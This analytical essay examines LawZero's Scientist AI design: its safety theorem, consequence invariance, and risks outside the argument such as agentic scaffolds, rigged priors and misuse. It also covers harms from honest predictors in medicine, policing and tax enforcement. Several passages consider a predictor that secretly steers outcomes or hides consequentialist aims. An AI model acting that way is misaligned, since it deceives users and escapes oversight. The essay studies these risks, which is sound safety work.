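Bengio and colleagues prove that the bound follows if C_bad exists and training never produces a kind of Predictor that was impossible at the start. They don't prove that either C_bad or R_shell is small, and they say that neither can be computed directly in practice. In its announcement, LawZero calls the chance of training a dangerous system "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. That claim depends mostly on the conditions, because the theorem doesn't give a figure for the chance.

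The case for a small R_shell is partly geometric. Each possible question can be treated as a separate direction in which a Predictor can err. Suppose there are a billion directions, and a disaster requires large errors in 10,000 of them. If errors point in random directions, those 10,000 will on average contain one part in 100,000 of the total squared error. The chance that they contain a much larger share shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows.

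However, the errors of a trained system often have a common cause. A Predictor that has wrongly learned that flattery never hurts anyone could misjudge all 10,000 of the chatbot's critical turns. If 1% of Predictors had learned this, about 1% would make all 10,000 errors, rather than the fraction of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ expected if the errors were independent.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous Predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss. They expect a systematic mistake of this kind to raise the loss by clashing with other things the Predictor has learned, such as which statements imply or contradict each other. That is plausible for a mistake about flattery, because there is plenty of evidence about flattery, but less plausible for a subject on which the Predictor has little evidence.

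The paper proposes training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. It also proposes checking whether anything visible to the training process, such as the size of its adjustments, helps to identify the dangerous ones. If so, C_bad may be large.

Finding many dangerous Predictors would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not establish it. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in a million are dangerous, testers would have to examine about three million Predictors chosen at random from a band and find no dangerous ones. Nobody is likely to do this with large networks, so the case for a small R_shell will probably have to rest on theory.

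Readers who doubt that C_bad is small can use a simpler result. With enough computing power, the Predictor should approach Pₙ, and if Pₙ is safe behind the guardrail, the trained system will eventually be safe too. This still assumes that the Predictor becomes accurate and that the ideal guardrail keeps total risk below A_safe. Limiting the risk of each answer doesn't guarantee that the total stays below A_safe, as the ten answers above show.

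### Is "non-agentic" only a label?

Critics of the 2025 proposal have objected that "non-agentic" may describe only what people call a system's outputs. In the proposal, Bengio and colleagues treat a chess-playing AI as goal-directed and an ordinary classifier as not. But someone could train a classifier to sort chess moves by quality. The same program would be a classifier if people only read its ratings and a chess engine if they always played the move it rated highest.

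Bengio and colleagues partly agree, saying that a system built around the Predictor may be agentic even if the Predictor is not. Their design puts any agency in the scaffold, where people can read the code and see what its goal is.

The labels also don't capture a difference that would appear if the player started choosing the lowest-rated move. An honest classifier would keep its ratings the same and the player would lose, whereas a program that had learned to bring about wins would reverse its ratings so that the player still won. Leaving aside forecasts that change what they forecast, an honest answer doesn't depend on what people plan to do with it.

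The July 2026 paper formally defines consequence invariance in terms of only a Predictor's answers. In a simplified version of one of its examples, a counter starts at zero on a number line and moves one step left or right every second. The chance that it moves right is whatever the Predictor publishes, provided it is between 25% and 75%. Any forecast in that range makes itself correct, so accuracy does not favor one forecast within it over another.

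A Predictor whose goal was for the counter to reach +5 could take advantage of this by publishing 75% whenever the counter was to the left of +5 and 25% whenever it was to the right.

The definition rules this out by comparing the world with its mirror image, in which left and right are swapped. Before the counter starts moving, both versions are equally likely. A Predictor with no preference between them must give mirrored answers, so if it publishes 75% at +3, it must publish 25% at −3. The Predictor steering toward +5 publishes 75% in both places, so it doesn't meet the definition.

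A Predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same whenever we swap possible futures in a way that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. Bengio and colleagues prove that the ideal predictor Pₙ is consequence-invariant. "Non-agentic" can therefore have a precise meaning instead of being just a label, which is a good reply to the objection.

A trained Predictor won't necessarily have the property. A newly initialised network almost certainly won't, and the formal requirement is only that the training process treat the swapped futures alike. How this requirement relates to the practical rule against rewarding answers for their effects is still being worked out. The definition also misses some steering. A Predictor that always pushed the counter back toward zero would satisfy it, because zero is its own mirror image.

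A related worry is that having goals might make a system better at predicting. In a discussion of *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one reader objects that developers don't start with an agent trapped in a box, because they normally fit predictors to past observations and then extend them to the future. Another replies that the best-fitting model is still likely to be a consequentialist, a system that chooses its outputs for their effects, because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb.

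Bengio and colleagues answer that such a hidden optimiser could cause serious harm in two ways. It could let its aims show in the system's explanations, where people could find them, or it could sustain a long pattern of wrong safety estimates, which would raise the loss. They concede that a network might hold beliefs it can't put into words. In that case, their reply, like the main argument, depends on dangerous patterns being rare.

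### What the argument leaves out

Bengio and colleagues limit their argument to misalignment that arises in the Predictor itself. They list many things it doesn't cover, but don't sort them by kind of risk. The main ones fall roughly into the following groups.

| Outside the argument | Kind of risk |
|---|---|
| Honest mistakes from too little data or computing power | Accident |
| Hazards that the evidence doesn't reveal | Accident |
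| People using an honest Predictor to cause harm | Misuse |
| A prior or dataset engineered to steer the answers | Misuse |
| Agentic scaffolds built around the Predictor | Misuse or structural risk, and possibly misalignment |
| Several Predictors interacting | Mostly structural risk |

Even an isolated honest mistake can be serious. For example, one wrong estimate about a drug could kill a patient. The safety argument barely applies to such mistakes because it concerns harms that need many coordinated errors.

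More computing power can reduce the errors that come from imperfect training, but it can't reveal a hazard that is missing from the evidence. Suppose a new solvent is poisonous and no record contains evidence of this. The ideal predictor will give a low probability of harm, and a perfectly trained Predictor will give the same estimate. The guardrail will let the answer through, and under the paper's definition nothing dangerous will have happened. I would call this an accident in most cases, but it is also structural if manufacturers have the relevant test results and commercial reasons to keep them secret.

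In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues warned that people could misuse a non-agentic system not only by asking it dangerous questions but also by turning it into an unguarded agent, perhaps for military or economic purposes. Someone would ask the system how to achieve a goal, act on the answer, report what happened and ask again. This could happen even if every answer were honest. To prevent it, Bengio and colleagues suggested technical guardrails, security around the system, and legal measures.

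Someone could also rig the prior or the data so that the Predictor gives the answers they want while still counting as honest. Bengio and colleagues think that contextualization makes this difficult, since a planted document counts only as evidence that somebody wrote it. They don't claim that it rules out attacks on the contextualization process. They also leave out hostile queries, including text disguised as an instruction to the system, although they expect the design to give some protection against them.

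Agentic scaffolds are the hardest item to classify. Building one to do harm is misuse, but if a company builds one to avoid losing its customers to a rival, the risk is structural. Misalignment can also return if well-meaning developers give the scaffold a badly worded objective and it steers toward something they didn't intend, though the objective would at least be in code that people can inspect. LawZero says its current research is moving toward agentic extensions, so this exclusion may soon matter a good deal.

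Lu and Bengio describe a modest version, in which a scaffold proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates whether the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and the system compares these estimates with limits people have set. They present Scientist AI as one of several layers of protection, alongside controls on what an agent can access and independent checks on what it does.

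The theorem also covers only a single Predictor. Suppose twenty companies draw water from the same underground source, and each asks its own Predictor whether it can safely pump a little more. Each company's extra pumping adds only a small risk, so all twenty guardrails let the plans through, and the source runs dry. If one company had not pumped more, the outcome would have changed little. This structural risk can arise even if every Predictor is accurate, because each guardrail counts only the harm added by the answer it checks.

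Bengio and colleagues discussed competitive pressure at some length in 2025, but it isn't on the 2026 list. They wrote that people are more likely to lose control of an AI by accident when its developer is less cautious, for example because of perceived competition. They compared the race between companies and countries to the Cuban Missile Crisis, and argued that competition also favours more autonomous systems. They saw global coordination as the only solution, and hoped that a safer way to get the benefits of AI would make coordination easier.

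In an appendix to the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues address the worry that rivals with agents would outcompete any non-agentic system. They reply that the scaffold can search for information, use tools and supply whatever agency a task needs, while the Predictor stays unchanged. This may well keep Scientist AI competitive, but the more agency an operator adds to the scaffold, the more of the system's behaviour is not covered by the safety argument.

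## How can well-meaning operators cause harm with an honest predictor?

The argument for Scientist AI's safety doesn't cover honest mistakes, or the harm that careful people can do with a correct answer. Both can happen without an agentic scaffold. Operators can ask about the wrong thing, choose the option whose estimate is most inflated, act on a forecast in a way that makes it come true, or stop checking the answers they get. LawZero has no finished Predictor to study in use, so the evidence comes from simpler systems, mostly in medicine, and from arithmetic.

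### Asking about costs and acting on needs

The best-documented case involves an older and much simpler program than today's language models. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that American health organisations used to pick patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. This care was expensive, so hospitals wanted to reserve it for the people with the greatest needs. By industry estimates, programs of this type scored about 200 million Americans a year.

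The program gave each patient a score based on the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital in the study automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores and medical records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients from 2013 to 2015. They also knew that the developers had trained the program to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year.

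The program predicted costs well. Black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147 on average, and White patients with that score cost $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The program did not take race as an input, and anyone who checked for racial bias by comparing scores with costs would have found hardly any.

But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues mention possible reasons for the lower spending, including practical obstacles such as transport and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' attitudes. Because hospitals spent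 less on equally sick Black patients, an accurate forecast of spending necessarily ranked them too low for their health needs.

To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health disappeared. This raised the Black share of the patients whom the hospital automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

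They then trained three new predictors in the same way, changing only what each one predicted. The first three columns of figures show the share of each outcome found among the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
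| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last. A developer comparing the three predictors' accuracy would still have little reason to worry about which one to choose, because they all predict all three outcomes reasonably well.

Nothing in the study suggests that anyone wanted this result. Sick people cost more on average, the extra care was partly meant to save money, and predicting costs was normal practice in the industry. When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then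 tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities*, that forbids hospitals and insurers receiving federal health funding to discriminate through such tools. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk of discrimination.

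Scientist AI would remove one cause of the original mistake. The program's developers had to predict something recorded in their data, and insurance claims record costs precisely. Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to estimate unobserved facts as well, such as a patient's health, which it would infer from diagnoses, test results and bills together. It could learn that the same illness leads to smaller bills for some people. A hospital could then ask the Predictor directly how ill a patient is.

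They also require the Predictor to turn ambiguity in a question into uncertainty in the answer. Suppose a hospital asks whether a patient has "high needs". If the answer would be 90% on one reading and 10% on another, and both readings are equally plausible, the Predictor should return about 50%. This is better than confidently answering a question the hospital didn't mean to ask. But the hospital can't tell from the figure alone whether the uncertainty comes from the patient's condition or from the wording of the question.

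None of this helps a hospital that asks a clear question about costs, because it will get an honest answer about costs. Asking about illness may not be right either, since the extra care is meant to make people healthier. A patient with six untreatable conditions may gain less from it than a patient with two neglected ones. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that finding the patients who would benefit most is a problem of cause and effect, which health systems simplify by assuming that the neediest will benefit most.

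### Choosing the plan with the highest estimate

Operators often ask a predictor about many options and choose the one with the best prediction. Suppose a health ministry compares 100 hospital plans by how many more lives each would save per year than current practice. The true values have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5, so most plans would save or lose fewer than ten lives a year. The ministry runs a pilot study of each plan, and the results have a random error with a standard deviation of 10.

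The pilot results then have a variance of 5² + 10² = 125, or a standard deviation of about 11.2. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the top-scoring plan scores about 28. Real differences between the plans account for only 25/125, or one fifth, of the variation in scores. On average, the top-scoring plan therefore saves one fifth of 28, or 5.6 lives a year. About one time in nine, it will be worse than what the hospitals were already doing.

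Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Each pilot is unbiased on its own, but picking the highest score favours plans whose errors happened to be large and positive. The gap between the winner's score and its actual worth grows with the number of plans. With 10,000 plans, the winner would score about 43 and be worth about 8.6.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is the kind of reasoning that LawZero wants to build into the Predictor. If v is a plan's true value and s its score in the pilot, a Bayesian who knows how much plans and pilots vary will estimate

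E(v | s) = (25 / 125) × s.

For a score of 28 this gives 5.6, so a correct Bayesian predictor isn't subject to the curse. If all the pilots were equally noisy, the ministry would still choose the same plan, but it would know how little to expect and might decide that the plan wasn't worth its price. If some pilots were less noisy than others, it might choose differently. A plan that scored 8 in a large pilot with an error of only 2 has an expected value of 8 × 25/29, or about 6.9, which is higher than the 5.6 for the plan that scored 28.

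Users of Scientist AI therefore face a narrower danger than the curse in general. One source of it is a wrong prior. Suppose the Predictor has learned about hospital plans mostly from journals, which favor successes, and it treats the true values as varying with a standard deviation of 20. It will then keep 80% of each score (400/500) instead of 20% (25/125), and report that the winning plan should save about 22 lives. Contextualized records show who published what and where, so the Predictor might infer that failures are missing, but it would need some evidence of those failures to know how many.

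The trained Predictor's errors can also reintroduce the curse. In the ministry's case, the ideal answers for the 100 plans vary with a standard deviation of about 2.2. If the Predictor's answers have random errors with a standard deviation of 3, its highest answer will be about 9.4, but that plan will be worth only about 3.4.

Bengio and colleagues address errors of this type under the name "epistemic caution", and are most concerned about answers that are much too confident. With the tolerance set at 10%, the Predictor fails if it returns more than 95% when the ideal answer is below 90%, or less than 5% when the ideal answer is above 10%. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare among the questions operators ask as training continues, provided the Predictor's answers converge on the ideal ones. They accept that some overconfident answers will remain after any finite amount of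 training.

A long search can find the few answers that the Predictor gets wrong. Suppose chemists ask about a million molecules and keep every one that the Predictor rates more than 95% likely to be safe. Twenty molecules deserve that rating. If the Predictor also gives it by mistake to one in 50,000 of the others, about twenty more will join the shortlist. Half the shortlist will be wrongly included, although the Predictor made this error on only 0.002% of the questions.

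The designers recommend leaving a margin. If the Predictor is normally within two percentage points of the ideal answer and the chemists can accept a 5% risk, they should insist on an answer below 3%. This works for typical errors, but a search through a million candidates tends to find atypical ones. Fresh evidence is better protection. If the ministry ran a second pilot of its winning plan, the new score would average 5.6, because the ministry wouldn't have selected the plan for its luck in that pilot.

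### Forecasts that come true at the patients' expense

A correct answer to a reasonable question can also do harm by changing what people do. Suppose a hospital has always treated a group of seriously ill patients, and 40% of them survive, while only 10% would survive without treatment. A predictor trained on the hospital's records correctly gives each of these patients a 40% chance of survival.

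The treatment is unpleasant and in short supply, so the hospital decides to give it only to patients whose chance of survival is above 50%. The doctors thought they were sparing people a treatment that would probably fail. The hospital stops treating this group, and 10 in every 100 survive instead of 40.

Checking the predictor's performance may not reveal the problem. A common test measures how often the predictor gives a higher forecast to a patient who survived than to one who died, counting ties as half. Suppose the hospital also treats, and continues to treat, an equally large group with a 70% chance of survival. The predictor would score 0.65 before the new rule and 0.81 after it, because more of the patients with low forecasts would die. If the hospital later retrained the predictor on its recent records, the forecast for the untreated group would fall to 10%, matching the group's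 actual survival rate.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, preprint 2023, published in *Patterns* in 2025) analyses cases like this mathematically. It describes a class of models that harm a group of patients when doctors use them, but remain just as good at distinguishing patients who will do well from those who will not.

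A predictor is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive. Hospitals usually want a predictor to stay calibrated after they introduce it. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a predictor which is well calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for deciding on treatment. If 40% of the group survived before and 40% survive now, introducing the predictor hasn't changed their survival rate. In the example, calibration fails as soon as the hospital adopts its rule, since the forecast is 40% and only 10% survive. An alert statistician would notice this, but might conclude that the predictor had been too optimistic and retrain it, which would hide the harm. The proofs show that this can happen, but not how often it does.

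The hospital could have avoided the mistake by asking two questions about each patient, one assuming it treats the patient and one assuming it doesn't.

| Group | Survive if treated | Survive if untreated | Lives saved per 100 treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better outlook | 70% | 65% | 5 |
| Worse outlook | 40% | 10% | 30 |

With 100 patients in each group and 100 treatments available, the hospital's rule would give every treatment to the group with the better outlook, and 80 of the 200 patients would survive. If the other group received the treatments, 105 would survive. Forecasting survival was the wrong way to decide whom to treat, much as forecasting costs was the wrong way to judge who was ill.

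The wording of these questions matters because asking how treated patients fare is different from asking what would happen if the hospital treated this one. Suppose doctors have treated 80 out of 100 severe cases of a disease and 20 out of 100 mild ones. Treatment raises survival from 10% to 40% in severe cases and from 80% to 90% in mild ones. Of the 100 treated patients, 50 survive, and of the 100 untreated patients, 66 survive. The treatment helps in both severe and mild cases, but it looks harmful overall because doctors mostly gave it to patients who were already more likely to die.

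Bengio and colleagues build this distinction into the Predictor's language. They borrow the notation do(·) from the study of causation, where do(treat) means intervening to treat someone, as opposed to learning that someone was treated. An honest Predictor should be able to answer both of the hospital's questions correctly if the records show how severe each case was, and should be uncertain if they don't. The evidence can also become outdated. A hospital that stopped treating a group ten years ago has no recent records of how well the treatment works for that group, and may need a new trial to find out.

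#### When the forecast itself is the cause

The hospital's forecast, like the published warning about the bank, is a case of performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two goals a developer might have. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that its own use produces would leave it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model would be more accurate when each is judged on the data that its own use produces. Both definitions concern accuracy, so a model that meets either one can still make people worse off.

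LawZero's scaffold applies a similar test to single answers when it looks for a figure that will remain correct after publication. For a statement y in context x, the published probability q must satisfy

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)).

Bengio and colleagues suggest teaching the Predictor how forecasts can influence results by setting up small artificial situations in which they do, and adding the outcomes to the training data.

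The equation can have more than one solution. Suppose the hospital had set its threshold at 30%. If the scaffold publishes 40%, doctors treat the patients and 40% survive. If it publishes 10%, doctors withhold treatment and 10% survive. Both forecasts are self-fulfilling. If the scaffold is designed to choose the less harmful outcome, it will publish 40%, and 30 more patients per 100 will survive than if it had published 10%.

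Judging the forecasts by accuracy would lead to the opposite choice. One common measure is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for survival, 0 for death), where lower is better. It is 0.24 for the 40% forecast and 0.09 for the 10% forecast, because the outcome is easier to predict when nearly everyone dies. A developer who rewarded a predictor for its accuracy after release would be rewarding it for the deaths, which is a good practical reason for LawZero's ban on that kind of training.

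With the threshold at 50%, as in the original example, publishing 40% leads doctors to withhold treatment, so 10% is the only forecast that comes true. The scaffold's search for a self-confirming forecast would therefore end at the harmful one. If the operators had listed the patient's death as a harm, the guardrail would probably withhold that figure, and doctors might then go on treating as before. The operators would do better to ask the two separate questions.

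Publishing a forecast can change the outcome in a way that makes every possible figure wrong. Suppose an app publishes the chance of a traffic jam on a bridge. If the figure is below 50%, drivers flock to the bridge and the chance of a jam rises to 90%. If it is 50% or more, they stay away and the chance drops to 10%. Bengio and colleagues would have the scaffold publish the figure with the smallest error, but here even that figure is off by 40 percentage points. It would be more useful to tell the city's traffic managers how drivers will react and let them decide what to do about the bridge.

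### Leaning on the answers

Operators who ask good questions can still come to trust the predictor's answers too much. They may follow a wrong answer that they would once have caught, or lose the skill they need when no answer is available.

The most striking evidence on skill comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied four Polish centres that began using AI to spot growths in the bowel during examinations. It compared examinations that doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

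The doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and they still did many examinations without the AI after they began using it. If the AI caused the drop, a fair amount of unaided practice did not prevent it.

But the study was observational. The researchers didn't assign some doctors to work with AI and others to work without it, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed. For example, the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, so the doctors may have been more hurried or more tired. The researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but there could be other differences they didn't measure. Only 19 doctors took part, and the study was too short to show whether their skill would recover. The result is a reason to run a randomised trial, and for hospitals to watch their own detection rates in the meantime.

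Experiments give firmer evidence that people follow bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73% on average and the others 85%, even though all 44 had taken a course on using AI. The trial was small and used invented cases, and doctors may be more careful with real patients.

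Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people for *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They set puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong, and offered an AI assistant that sometimes gave false answers. In the first experiment, people offered the assistant scored about 25 percentage points higher than people without it when the AI was right, and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. In a later experiment, the researchers paid people for correct answers and told them how they were doing, but wrong advice still lowered their scores.

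By those figures, an assistant that was right more than about 38% of the time would have improved people's scores on average. So these results are not an argument against using a very accurate predictor, but they suggest that people won't reliably notice when it is wrong.

At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors saw extra information about each patient and could have corrected the program's ranking. Of the patients who entered the extra-care scheme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with the same scores would have made that figure 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%. The doctors therefore corrected a small part of the bias at most. Other things also affected enrolment, such as which practice a patient attended, so trust in the score may not be the whole explanation.

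An honest Predictor would avoid some causes of misplaced trust. It would have no incentive to flatter. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., 2026) found that people trusted flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. The Predictor would also give a probability of 60% when the evidence supported only 60%, whereas a chatbot might give a fluent and confident paragraph.

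LawZero also plans to let the system show the statements behind an answer. This might have saved the man with chest pain in the earlier example, whose record left out his long flight. If the doctor had seen that the 2% estimate depended partly on the statement "the patient has not travelled recently", the nurse who had spoken to him could have corrected it. But the doctor would have had to read the explanation, and busy doctors may stop reading explanations after seeing many sound ones.

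The Predictor can also decline to answer when answering would be risky, but this creates a problem that *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, so people face the hardest cases with the least practice. Suppose a doctor used to judge 1,000 scans a year and now judges only the 50 for which the system gives no answer. Those 50 are probably the hardest of the 1,000, and she no longer gets practice from the other 950.

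More accurate predictions could still leave patients better off. Suppose a predictor gets 200 out of 10,000 cases wrong, and careful doctors catch half of its errors, leaving 100. If an improved version gets 100 wrong and the doctors now catch only 10, 90 errors remain. But the comparison holds only while the system is working and the cases resemble the ones it learned from. During a long breakdown or an outbreak of a new disease, patients would depend on skills that their doctors had stopped using.

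### How much would greater accuracy help?

Perfect foresight would end the optimizer's curse, because there would be no errors to select. It would also make blind trust harmless while the system was running. It would not help a hospital that asked about costs when it cared about illness. Nor would it help patients whom the hospital had decided not to treat, for whom a forecast of 10% would be exactly right. A better predictor can answer the questions whose answers would prevent these harms, but only if the operator thinks to ask them.

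Some disputes over predictions would end only if the predictions were perfect. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) describes an argument over COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial discrimination because its errors affected Black and White people unequally. Northpointe, the company behind it, replied that the program was calibrated, so a given score meant the same risk for everyone.

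An honest predictor can be correct on average for two groups and still lead a court to wrongly label people in one group as high risk more often. Suppose the evidence supports only two estimates of a person's chance of reoffending, 60% and 20%, and both are correct on average in each group. In one group of 100 people, 50 receive the higher estimate and 50 the lower, so 40 reoffend. In another group of 100, 25 receive the higher estimate and 75 the lower, so 30 reoffend. A court that treats 60% as high risk will wrongly put 20 of the 60 people in the first group who don't reoffend into that category, or 33%. In the second group it will do this to 10 of 70, or 14%.

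A predictor provably cannot have both calibration and equal error rates across groups, except in special cases such as perfect prediction or groups that reoffend at the same rate. Outside those cases, a court has to decide which kind of equality matters more, and the predicted probabilities don't determine that choice.

Prediction may sometimes be the wrong tool. Kusner and Loftus (2020) argue in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that a more accurate model for predictive policing would leave many of the ethical concerns about the practice unsolved, and could even hide structural problems, such as officers patrolling neighbourhoods where they don't live. Police records also depend on where officers look for crime. If a forecast sends more officers to one district, they will record more offences there, and the forecast will seem right. An honest Predictor could try to distinguish crimes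 committed from crimes recorded if the police chief thought to ask.

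## Do the goals pass only to malicious people, or also to institutions?

An honest Predictor doesn't favour any outcome, so the goal has to come from whoever acts on its answers. That could be a criminal, but it could also be a ministry or a company that has pursued the same goal for decades. The goal can enter at several points, some of which look like technical settings.

### Where a goal enters

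Suppose a tax office that pays childcare benefits wants to reduce fraud. It asks the Predictor what each of three policies would do in a year. The second and third columns show the estimates.

| Policy | Money recovered | Families wrongly accused | Money recovered minus €20,000 per family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check only claims that contradict other records | €20 million | 100 | €18 million |
| Check the riskiest claims, and ask for missing papers before reclaiming anything | €45 million | 600 | €33 million |
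| Reclaim the whole benefit after any error | €85 million | 4,600 | −€7 million |

If the office ranks the policies by money recovered, it will reclaim the whole benefit after any error. If it counts each wrong accusation as a cost of €20,000, it will ask for missing papers first. The predictions are the same in both cases. The harshest policy ranks first whenever the office sets that cost below €10,000, and the mildest whenever it sets it above €50,000. The office can learn from further evidence what an accusation does to a family, but not how much it should care.

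The office may also never ask about wrong accusations. It then counts only money, and in effect gives no weight to the harm of wrongly accusing a family. This is easier to miss than a low figure in the code, because there is no figure for anyone to object to.

The guardrail requires further choices, the first being how to define the harmful event H. Bengio and colleagues think a definition that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. For their purposes the definition can be imperfect, because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the system.

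Suppose H is "the office wrongly accuses more than 1,000 families this year", and the Predictor puts its probability at 10% if the scaffold withholds an answer and 40% if the scaffold releases it. The increase in log-odds is about 1.8, so the guardrail blocks the answer if the threshold is 1 but not if it is 2. If the designers had set H at 10,000 families, the two probabilities might be 1% and 1.5%. The increase would be only 0.4, and the answer would pass under either threshold. If an office listed "fraud costs us more than €50 million" as the harm, its guardrail could even block advice to be more lenient with families.

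The last way an institution's goals can enter the system is through the scaffold's rule for choosing among self-confirming answers. Suppose the office publishes the share of claims it expects to find faulty in each district, and sends more inspectors where that share is higher. Forecasts of 20% and 5% for the same district would both come true, because many inspectors would find faults in 20% of the claims and a few would find them in only 5%. An office that wants money will have its scaffold choose 20%, while one that wants to leave people alone will have it choose 5%.

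Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the choice could ignore consequences, for instance by picking the prediction that commits least about the future. On a natural reading, that is the forecast closer to 50%, so this rule would choose 20% and send in the inspectors. Nobody would have chosen the rule to target the families in that district, but they would be treated the same as under the rule that maximises money.

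LawZero's requirement that such rules be explicit would let an auditor find out which one the tax office uses and object to it. But the office would still be allowed to rank its policies by money.

### People who mean harm

An AI system doesn't need to plan or understand power to cause a disaster if a person can supply the planning and understanding. Many arguments about dangerous AI, however, rest on the assumption that a single system has everything it needs. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, for example, worries about AI that combines advanced capability, the ability to make and carry out plans, and an accurate understanding of what gaining or losing power would lead to.

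In Nick Bostrom's story of the paperclip maximiser, an AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible works out that it should turn everything into paperclips, including people. The story can be changed so that the AI is brilliant at production but never considers power. Its owner decides when to expand and hides the project from anyone who might stop it, and everyone except the owner still loses control of the future. Stuxnet, the computer program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, is a real but much smaller example of a system that had no goals and relied on the people behind it to do the planning.

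An AI without goals of its own still forms an agent together with its owner, but it matters a good deal that the goals are the owner's. Police, courts and access rules already work on people, whereas preventing an AI from acquiring its own goals is an unsolved technical problem. People who direct an AI also have to communicate with it and with each other, which gives investigators evidence to look for, and one person can supervise only a limited number of systems.

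This is the familiar danger of powerful tools in the wrong hands, but a general AI would help with many more kinds of wrongdoing than a single weapon does, and copying software costs almost nothing. The low cost of copying matters less if a developer keeps the system on its own computers and nobody steals it.

Alignment research won't by itself prevent misuse, because an AI that reliably does what its user wants is no protection against a user who wants something terrible. Supporters of the argument add that disasters directed by people may come first, because they require less of the AI. That claim about timing is weaker now, since companies already had capable agents in 2026. It would regain some force if the world adopted LawZero's design, because developers would then be deliberately building capable AI that doesn't plan.

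Scientist AI would do less than the AI in the altered paperclip story, because the owner's machine makes things and a Predictor only answers questions. But planning consists largely of thinking up options and judging them, and an honest Predictor would be very good at judging. Suppose a man has thought of 100 plans, only one of which would work, and he can try just one. Picking at random gives him a 1% chance of success, but if he could ask a Predictor about all 100 and get accurate answers, he would almost certainly find the right one.

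LawZero intends the guardrail and access restrictions to stop a malicious person from getting answers that would help him do harm. Even if he got them, he would still need money, skill and perhaps helpers who kept quiet. Many individuals will fail because they lack these. An institution already has a budget, a staff and often the legal authority to do what it plans, and its questions look like ordinary business.

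### Can an institution have a goal of its own?

The philosopher Christian List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that an institution such as a tax office can literally want something. He defines an agent as something with states representing how things are, states representing how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. His examples of group agents include firms, courts, churches and states.

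List argues that we can't explain what such bodies do without treating them as agents. Economists explain a firm's prices by supposing that it pursues profit, and List thinks a firm may fit the textbook model of a self-interested maximiser better than any human. If the best explanation of something requires a property, we have a provisional reason to believe that the property is real. The argument doesn't apply to every group. Nobody explains anything by attributing a goal to the pedestrians on a street, and when workers strike, List attributes the agency to the individual workers. The members of a group agent don't have to agree with one another.

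On List's account, an institution already has goals and the means to act on them. A Predictor gives it more accurate beliefs, which are the part of agency that institutions most often get wrong.

Showing that a group's aims can differ from those of its members takes a further argument, which List and the philosopher Philip Pettit base on a puzzle about voting. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, Pettit (2001) imagines three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious and the measure would work. Two think the danger is serious and two think the measure would work, but only one believes both. The proposal fails if they vote on it directly, but passes if they vote on each question separately and accept the conclusion that follows.

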